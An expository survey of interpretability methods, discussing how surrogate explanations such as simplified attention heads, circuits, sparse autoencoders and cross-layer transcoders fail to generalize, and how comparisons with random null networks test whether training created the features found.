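In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested compressed models in this way. They trained small transformers on strings of matched brackets, such as "([])[]", with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The transformers had to predict closing brackets whose partners were at least 10 positions back.

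The team then tested the networks on three kinds of new string:

- **Seen structures** follow a pattern of opening and closing from the training data but use different bracket types.
- **Unseen structures** follow new patterns.
- **Unseen depths** have deeper nesting than any training string.

The networks' accuracy was perfect on seen structures, nearly perfect on unseen structures and about 75% on unseen depths. They seem to compute the nesting depth at each position in the first layer, then use it in the second layer's attention head to find the most recent unmatched bracket.

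Friedman and colleagues simplified only this second head. In one version, they collected its keys and queries on 1,000 training strings, found the directions along which these vectors vary most, and discarded the other directions. In another, they replaced each key and query with the nearest of a limited number of typical ones. A third version, one-hot attention, puts all the attention on the highest-scoring position and is not fitted to data.

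With only four directions, the simplified model matched the network's predictions on nearly 100% of seen structures but often differed on unseen ones, where the network was still nearly always right. With eight directions, it performed poorly in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the network handled well. Clustering produced a similar gap, so anyone who relied on these surrogates would have underestimated how well the network performs.

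One-hot attention would have led a researcher to the opposite mistake, expecting the network to handle deep nesting better than it does. This surrogate matched the network well except on unseen depths, where it was slightly more accurate than the network. On deep strings, the network often gives the right bracket the most attention but spreads too much over other positions, and one-hot attention removes that spread.

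The team repeated the test on larger transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these on Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. On characters that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified models matched its predictions less often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. Agreement was not clearly lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

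The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Reducing one head to 16 directions lowered agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. The head appears to be an induction head, which copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. Gaps were smaller for spaces and keywords, which the network can often predict from nearby characters. Agreement of 75% is poor, so a careful researcher would have rejected that surrogate on the Java results alone. The bracket result is more worrying because the predictions on familiar structures showed no sign of the problem.

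These networks were small, and simplifying a whole circuit instead of one head might produce larger gaps. Friedman and colleagues leave both questions open.

### How a small direction can matter

Methods that keep the directions with the most variance assume that directions that vary little also matter little. This assumption can fail. Suppose a network computes the score a + 10b from two internal values, a and b, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The surrogate keeps a and sets b to its average, 0.

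| Inputs | Values of a | Values of b | Possible scores | Same answer from surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for fitting | 10 or −10 | 0.5 or −0.5 | 15, 5, −5, −15 | 100% |
| New | 2 or −2 | 0.5 or −0.5 | 7, 3, −3, −7 | 50% |

All combinations of a and b are equally common. On the fitting data, a has a variance of 100 and b a variance of 0.25, so a accounts for 99.8% of the total and any standard method will keep it. The sign of a also determines every answer the network gives on this data. On the new inputs, a is smaller, so b determines every answer, and the surrogate, which leaves out b, predicts the network's answer correctly only half the time.

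Refitting the surrogate on the new inputs would not help. On those inputs, the variance of a is 4, which is still 94% of the total, so the method would again discard b. The method does not account for the network multiplying b by 10.

Comparing full outputs instead of final answers would have revealed the problem earlier, because it can expose a computation that has not yet affected any answer. Discarding b never changes an answer on the fitting data, but it always changes the score by 5, and a alone accounts for only 80% of the variance in the score.

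Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found this kind of imbalance in trained networks. They trained small networks with 32 binary inputs to report an easy fact, the value of one input, and a hard fact, whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy fact accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed two clusters, separated only by the easy fact. Someone looking at the plot could have concluded that the network ignored the hard fact. Training on the hard fact first narrowed the difference but didn't remove it. Variance therefore partly reflects how hard a fact is to compute and when the network learned it.

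Friedman and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in the bracket networks. The simplified keys and queries preserve coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that the network needs on new structures. They also consider the simpler explanation that the fitting data did not include the relevant cases. If no training string is 11 deep, no cluster will represent that depth, and fitting on deeper strings should help. But more data will not help if the method discards a weak signal even when it is present.

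### Matching the network and matching the right answer

A surrogate that stays accurate on new inputs may no longer describe the network. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula explained about 65% of the variance in those predictions in the middle range and 29% in the lowest tenth of incomes. Part of that drop may come from the measure, because the network's predictions may vary less among cheaper homes, and the same error would then leave a smaller share of the variance explained.

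In the highest tenth of incomes, the share was again about 0.65, so the formula described the network about as well as before. But the formula now predicted actual prices better than the network did, after predicting them worse in the middle range, because the network's own accuracy on house prices had changed. A researcher who compared only accuracies would have learned little about how well the formula explained the network.

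The same confusion can arise with circuits. On a shifted set of prompts for a harder version of the indirect object task, Anani and colleagues' circuit was right 91% of the time and GPT-2 small 79%. They count this as better generalisation, which is reasonable if the goal is to isolate parts that can do the task. But as an explanation of GPT-2 small, the circuit fails on at least 12% of the prompts, because it gives the right answer where the model gives a wrong one.

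### Circuits on other versions of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran the most direct recent test of circuits in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing only the wording, difficulty or subject matter. In one task, entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to say what a particular box contains. For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 new prompts from its own variant and from related ones.

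They scored each circuit so that 1 means it matches the network's logit difference and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. A transfer failed if the imported circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Across three models, the 136 pairs of variants gave these results:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
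|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. This total mostly reflects entity binding, which supplied 101 of the pairs. Some of the failures may be small, but others were large. In a Qwen model, for example, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Every circuit for completing a repeated sequence transferred.

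Most often, a circuit transferred in only one direction. This could mean that one variant requires all the parts the other requires and more, or that two different mechanisms share some parts. Addition in a Llama model fits the first possibility, since a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three.

Bayat Makou and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in their copying task. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. This is probably because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. On subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and common-word circuits transferred better in four of five models. A circuit may therefore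 transfer well simply because it includes more of the network.

Anani and colleagues' results on the indirect object task also suggest that circuit size matters. Their best certified circuit on the original prompts had 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges, while the best one on a shifted set had 48.7%. Both were right every time. But the team chose the second size by its accuracy on the shifted prompts, so the result does not show that someone could have picked the right circuit in advance.

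How researchers run a circuit also affects whether it seems to transfer. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any part in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, so it could hide most failures.

### What successful and failed transfers mean

One remedy is to find the circuit on a mixture of prompts. Rai and colleagues tried this with two tasks that clearly use different circuits. In the Llama model, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as each separate circuit scored on its own task. About 98% of its edges appeared in at least one of the separate circuits. So a circuit can match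 the network across a wide range of prompts because it combines two mechanisms, and we can't tell this from its score.

Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this method mostly kept the two variants in separate groups. For the other pairs, it did not consistently do better than random grouping. A circuit that fails to transfer may still correctly describe how the network handles one kind of prompt, and the mistake would then be the label "entity binding".

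Evidence that a circuit explains a task should be compared with results from other tasks' circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples in six tasks and five models. When circuits were built from heads and whole MLPs, typically 78% to 89% of an example's circuit belonged to a core that recurred in at least half of the task's examples. Much of this core was general machinery: removing a task's own core lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's core, depending on the search method. Circuits built from individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit belonged to the recurring core.

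This is consistent with the poor transfer between addition and entity binding. Two tasks can depend on the same MLPs while each also depends on parts that the other doesn't. Removing one circuit then harms both tasks, but neither circuit is sufficient for both. A successful transfer between two sets of prompts is more informative if the same circuit fails on an unrelated task.

Some apparent failures come from the scoring. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that, with a reasonable search method, very bad scores on single prompts usually do not mean that the circuit lacks important edges. In one example, adding edges to a 31-edge circuit raised its error from 0.267 to around 80. Such scores divide by the size of the network's own effect, so a small absolute difference produces a very large error when that effect is close to zero. Checking the raw outputs helps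 rule this out before concluding that the network has switched to another mechanism.

### One language model in place of another

Researchers outside the leading companies often cannot see the internals of the models they most want to understand, so they study an open model and hope that the findings also hold for a closed one. The open model is then a surrogate for a different network, and the two may share no parts. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

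Their main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question they computed a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer minus the logarithm of the probability of the other. They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change, which they call the sentence's attribution. This gives two measures that need only the probabilities a company's interface may provide:

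prediction fidelity = r² between the two models' log-odds

attribution fidelity = r² between the two models' attributions

Here r² is the squared correlation between the two models' values. It is 1 if a straight line perfectly predicts one model's values from the other's, and 0 if a straight line doesn't help predict them. A related measure was used for tasks with more than two answers.

On BoolQ, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Random variation in the measurements does not explain the low attribution fidelity, since repeated runs suggested that values above 0.9 were achievable. Across seven test settings, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons between models. Two models can therefore give similar answers while relying on different sentences.

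But the size of the gap depends heavily on how one pools the questions. Suppose two models both have log-odds of 3 when the right answer is yes and −3 when it is no, plus noise with a variance of 1 that is independent between the models. Among questions with the same answer, r² is 0. If half the answers are yes and half are no, r² over all questions is 0.81, only because both models give higher log-odds when the answer is yes. Pooling doesn't raise r² for attributions in this way, because each attribution is the difference between the log-odds before and after a removal, which cancels the 3 or −3.

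Chlenski and colleagues checked for this by splitting the BoolQ questions:

| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Right answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Right answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Within each answer the gap nearly disappears, and it reverses on questions that both models answer correctly. The last two rows exaggerate the reversal, because selecting correct answers restricts the range of log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation. Still, the 360 comparisons show that overall agreement on answers is a poor predictor of agreement on reasons, though they do not establish that models generally agree more about answers than about reasons.

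Similar internals were not a reliable guide either. Among the open models, removing a sentence changed the final internal vector by similar amounts (median r² of 0.843), but the change's alignment with the direction that determines the answer was much less consistent (0.201). The models' attention patterns were very similar (r² of 0.904), yet one model's attention was almost no help in predicting another's attributions (0.002).

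An open model can still be useful for some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage had the most influence on GPT-4o. For the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a method that only counts shared words. For the other prompts, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where the guess was more likely to be right.

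These results concern multiple-choice answers and the influence of input text. Two models that respond to the same sentences may still process them differently. The study could not include the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces do not provide probabilities, so the evidence that Qwen can stand in for GPT-4o on BoolQ does not extend to them.

### What a claim about scope needs

Anyone who claims that a surrogate holds beyond its fitting data should state the range of inputs the claim covers. "Entity binding" is too broad a name for the Qwen circuit that worked for the first object but failed for the eighth. Others could test a claim that specified the model, the form of the prompt and the position of the object.

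The tests then have to cover that range, including its harder parts and the cases where the network makes mistakes. They should compare the surrogate's output with the network's, not with the right answer. Software is starting to make such tests routine. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and scoring circuits, measures stability across samples and transfer from one dataset to another. Choosing the inputs is still difficult. Friedman and colleagues point to neurons in the retina that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Experiments with simple bars and grids could not have revealed this behavior.

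Tests only sample a range of inputs, so the claim also needs a reason to expect the match to hold for untested inputs inside and outside that range. A proof is the strongest reason, and a proof like Hadad and colleagues' also establishes exactly which inputs the claim covers.

When a proof isn't feasible, evidence that the network uses the same parts throughout the range would help. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes measuring how consistent a model's circuit is across subtasks and links this consistency to how well the model generalises. Researchers can also monitor what the surrogate leaves out. In the two-value example, the surrogate gives the network's answer whenever 10b is smaller in magnitude than a. Someone with access to the network could check this condition on each new input without knowing the right answer, and stop relying on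 the surrogate when it fails.

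## Explanations found in untrained networks

The tests so far compare a surrogate with the network it describes. Researchers can also test the method that produced the surrogate by running the whole analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method still returns a convincing explanation, a convincing explanation of a trained network is not, on its own, evidence of what the network learned.

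The idea has a precedent in brain imaging. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many small volumes separately and did not correct for the number of tests. If each of 10,000 tests has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten false alarms are expected.

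### Sentiment in a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a similar demonstration using BERT, an early transformer language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The team ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this random network. At each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence, found the directions along which these averages varied most, and checked whether any direction correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong less than 5% of the time. The team deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and does not expect these correlations to remain significant after that correction.

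A simple probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than guessing. This result is harder to dismiss than the first, because the activations contain information about sentiment even though the network did not learn to compute it. A random network still gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different vectors, and these can remain different after passing through random layers, so a probe can learn which vectors go with which label.

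### Readable features without training

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the residual stream of each model and of three random versions:

- the model as it was before training;
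- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token vectors left in place.

The study also included a control that should fail, in which the trained model received a new random vector for each token every time that token appeared.

The team sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A Llama model read passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. Llama then saw passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether those tokens activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for the two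 versions.

The features of the trained and random models differed more than their scores did. One feature in the untrained model responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant coaches or running shoes. A feature in a fully randomised version responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and Llama described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread increased in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random versions. Some features in the trained model responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, which the average score does not show.

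There is a simple reason why a random network can contain readable features. Suppose a token's vector x is a combination of a few directions out of many:

x = Dz

Suppose x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of mostly zero amounts. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an autoencoder can still look for the same sparse pattern. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, and Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random MLPs sometimes made their inputs look even sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

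So the autoencoders may be correctly describing structure that comes from the text. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not establish that autoencoders find more in trained models than in untrained ones. They leave open whether autoencoders do.

### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Interventions can also have this problem, even though they test what activations do as well as what they contain. An interchange intervention copies an intermediate value from one run into another, so researchers need to know where the network keeps that value, which may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore often train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into an equal number of new variables. They copy some of these variables from one run into the other, convert the full set back into activations, and let the network continue.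 Training adjusts the map so that the network's outputs match the proposed algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

These maps are usually linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the maps can be any reversible function, then under certain conditions a perfect map exists between any network that does a task and any algorithm for that task. The most important conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input, carry out the algorithm's step itself, and choose activations that make the network give the required answer.

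The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so only the experiments cover untrained networks. On the indirect object task, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm whose one intermediate value records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a flexible map, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% in untrained Pythia models. The model with 410 million parameters only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave almost perfect accuracy from the start. In a much smaller network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on a yes-or-no task about which inputs are equal.

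Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability. In a separate experiment, the maps did badly on names that were missing from their training data, which suggests that they had memorised particular names. Testing on new names would catch some of these false explanations. Restricting the maps to linear ones also helps, but Sutter and colleagues could not justify that restriction formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they may learn part of the task. These results do not show that path patching on fixed heads, the method used to find the original indirect object circuit, would find a similar circuit in a random network.

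### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often group together as fragility:

- *Estimation error* comes from the particular sample, random seed or settings, and includes false alarms from uncorrected tests. The salmon is one example. Anani and colleagues cite another, in which circuits found with EAP-IG changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts.
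- *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. Eshbaugh's linear formula for the house-price network is an example.
- *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, like the circuits with A alone and B alone in the toy network.
- *A mismatch between measurement and claim* occurs when, for example, someone measures how well a probe can decode sentiment and reports that the network computes sentiment.

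Ordinary statistical corrections address estimation error, and comparisons with random networks address much of the mismatch between measurement and claim. Neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems. In the toy network, both single-node circuits would beat a random network, so the comparison would not help in choosing between them.

The remedy for tied explanations in the toy network was to add interventions, which helps when a network really has several sufficient routes. Explanations can also tie because the permitted explanations are too flexible, as with unrestricted alignment maps. In that case, the paper recommends restricting which explanations are permitted.

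### Comparing with a null network

The procedure for the comparison works with almost any method:

1. Choose a *null network*, which keeps the trained network's architecture but lacks the computation in question.
2. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, and compute it for the trained network.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on B null networks, including any searching or fitting, and compute the same score each time.
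4. Count the null networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and calculate

p = (1 + number of null networks scoring at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

If three out of 100 null networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen threshold, however few null networks there are. With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under a 5% threshold.

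The paper states that no dead-salmon results can remain if the null networks have entirely random weights. This claim is too strong, because a 5% threshold still allows a false alarm in one test out of 20 when there is no real difference. Someone who tests 12 layers needs to correct for this. The simplest correction is to lower the threshold for each layer to 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 null networks.

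The choice of null network determines what a good score means. Randomising every weight tests for anything that training contributed, while randomising one block tests what that block contributed. Shuffling the labels only tests whether the activations are related to the labels at all, so the probe on random BERT could pass this test. Some of these comparisons take little compute even for large models, because they need no retraining and at most one extra run of the network on each input.

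### Tests of known circuits

Researchers had already applied hypothesis tests to circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full network should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs.
- *Independence*: after researchers knock out the circuit, the score of what remains should be unrelated to the full network's score.
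- *Minimality*: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant edge, the team added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, so the right answer was available. Researchers had found the other four by hand.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
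|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (completing a later year) | fail | fail | fail |

The team could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect object circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit without making either less faithful. Passing the equivalence and independence tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a circuit passes unless the tests detect a difference, and the team did not measure how often they miss one.

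Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random circuits from the same trained network. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges, and the induction and Docstring circuits beat those containing 30%. The team concluded that known circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random. Their knockout results were less clear. For the indirect object and greater-than tasks, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire network when the replacement activations came from altered prompts, but not under zero ablation.

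Random circuits are a different null from random networks. They test whether the researchers chose the right parts of a trained network, but they cannot show that training created the mechanism. Mahale's multiverse study later used random circuits in a similar way.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes the same comparison in particle physics, for a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. A circuit of six attention heads scored 0.953, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect classification gives 1. Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and eight out of 200 did at least as well as the circuit. The formula above gives p = 9/201, or about 0.045. The circuit is better than most sets, but the network has 16 heads, which can form 8,008 sets of six. If 4% of those do at least as well, there are about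 320 of them.

### Random parts in the surrogate

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains each feature's direction. They froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the decoder's directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

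The milder version did nearly as well as a fully trained autoencoder. In one comparison on a Gemma model, its features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. It was also about as good for editing facts, such as changing the country that the model associates with Paris without changing the language spoken there. But this version can still learn a great deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

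The fully frozen versions are a stricter test. With a frozen decoder, the best single feature for a concept predicted it with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as with full training, but the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 with full training. In another type of autoencoder, freezing the decoder reduced the variance explained from 85% to 58%. Training the directions therefore much improves editing and the variance explained, but hardly affects how well the best single feature predicts a concept. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance.

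They also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance. One recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features that generated the data.

### What training adds

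*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies its procedure to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. For film-review sentiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers and a simple probe on averaged activations may miss much of what the network represents. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, much of the information is available from the word itself, and only the middle layers beat the random networks.

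The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model. The null networks kept the trained token vectors and had random weights only in the later layers. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this share to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. In the final layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the null networks.

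That result supports the claim that training the later layers made location easier to read from the activations. A high probe score alone would not have supported it, since most of the score comes from the token vectors. Similarly, finding a readable feature or a well-aligned algorithm does not by itself show that the network learned it. A better score than a suitable null network's is evidence that training contributed something the null lacks, but not that the model uses that information. Testing whether the model uses the locations of the place names would require intervening on the activations that carry them.

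## Attribution graphs and the replacement model behind them

The features in the previous section describe what a network's activations contain. To explain how the network reaches an answer, researchers also need to know how features affect one another. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for drawing these effects as a graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains and tests the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

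Attribution graphs describe a surrogate model, not Claude itself. To build a graph, the researchers train a transcoder, put it in place of Claude's MLPs, and correct its errors on one prompt. They then trace the effects between its features and discard most of the resulting graph. Each of these steps affects whether a finding about the graph is also true of Claude.

### The cross-layer transcoder

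To stand in for the MLPs, Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, the activations a(k) of that layer's features and the predicted MLP output ŷ(k) are

a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) x(k))

ŷ(k) = D(1→k) a(1) + D(2→k) a(2) + … + D(k→k) a(k)

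The encoder matrix E(k) determines what each feature responds to. The decoder matrix D(j→k) determines what the features of layer j add to the output of layer k. JumpReLU replaces values below a threshold with 0 and leaves larger ones unchanged.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = sum over layers k of ‖ŷ(k) − y(k)‖²

sparsity loss = λ × sum over features i of tanh(c × ‖d_i‖ × a_i)

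Here y(k) is the MLP's true output, a_i is the activation of feature i, and ‖d_i‖ is the norm of that feature's concatenated decoder vectors. λ and c are hyperparameters. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the sparsity loss roughly counts the active features.

Neither loss compares how the transcoder and the network respond to changes. Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on varied text, and matching every layer's output instead of only the final one, will make it harder for the transcoder to get the same results as the network through different steps. They acknowledge that this is not guaranteed.

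The largest cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Haiku. On average, 88 features were active per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku, so Haiku's transcoder, which produced the best-known results, is the less accurate of the two.

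The connections across layers make the graphs simpler. Ameisen and colleagues gave the research model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it completed with "Denmark". With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT reduced the chain to features in layer 1 that contribute directly to many later layers. The average path through the graph had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

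A shorter path is easier to follow but may be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph did not show this interaction, so it describes the wrong steps if the interaction also takes place in the network.

### Running the surrogate in place of the network

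The replacement model is the original network with the predictions of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in place of every MLP output. The attention layers are unchanged. This is a demanding test of the CLT, because an error in one layer changes the inputs to the next, and the CLT then receives activations unlike those it was trained on.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were snippets of varied text for which the original model predicted the next token correctly, but with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removed easy cases, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. The test also excluded every case the original model got wrong, so it cannot show whether the surrogate makes the same mistakes. The indirect object circuit, for example, scored highly but did not reproduce most of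 GPT-2 small's errors.

A surrogate that disagrees with the network half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model, with three further changes:

- At every layer and token position, they add an error term, which is the difference between the MLP's true output on this prompt and the CLT's prediction.
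- They fix each attention head's pattern, meaning how much weight it gives to each earlier position, at the values it has in the original network.
- They also fix the numbers by which the network divides the residual stream when it rescales it.

On this prompt, the local replacement model's outputs exactly match those of the original network. The error terms guarantee this match however bad the transcoder is, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

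Suppose an MLP turns an input x into x², and a surrogate computes 2x. On a prompt where x is 3, the MLP outputs 9 and the surrogate outputs 6, so the error term is 3. The local model computes 2x + 3, which gives 9. With an error term of 9, a surrogate that always outputs 0 would match just as well. If x then changes to 4, the MLP gives 16, while the two local models give 11 and 9. On the original prompt, applying the same correction at every layer of a transformer gives each layer exactly its original input, so the final output matches too.

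Hanna and Ameisen (2026) write in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the local model behaves like the original only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve near one point, since the approximation can diverge from the curve as soon as one leaves that point. To find out whether the surrogate and the network share a mechanism, researchers have to change something in both and compare the results.

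### Drawing and pruning the graph

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. An edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source, and w(s→t) is the amount by which one unit of that activation changes the target's input. To calculate w, the researchers add up the effects of the source's decoder vectors in each layer from its own to the last one before the target:

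w(s→t) = sum over these layers k of d_s(k)ᵀ J(k) e_t

Here d_s(k) is what the source adds at layer k, e_t is the target's encoder vector, and J(k) collects every route between them that goes only through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The graph represents effects that pass through another MLP as paths through other features.

Because attention and rescaling are fixed, the effects add up. If a Texas feature receives 3 from a Dallas feature, 1 from another feature and −0.5 from an error node, its total input is 3.5, which JumpReLU compares with the threshold. This breakdown is exact within the local model. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so researchers cannot trace effects back beyond them.

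Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. With these values in a matrix A, the total influence of each node on each other node, along paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They then keep the most influential nodes, up to about 80% of the total influence on the output, and the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Since the calculation uses absolute values, a node that pushes against the answer counts as much as one that pushes towards it.

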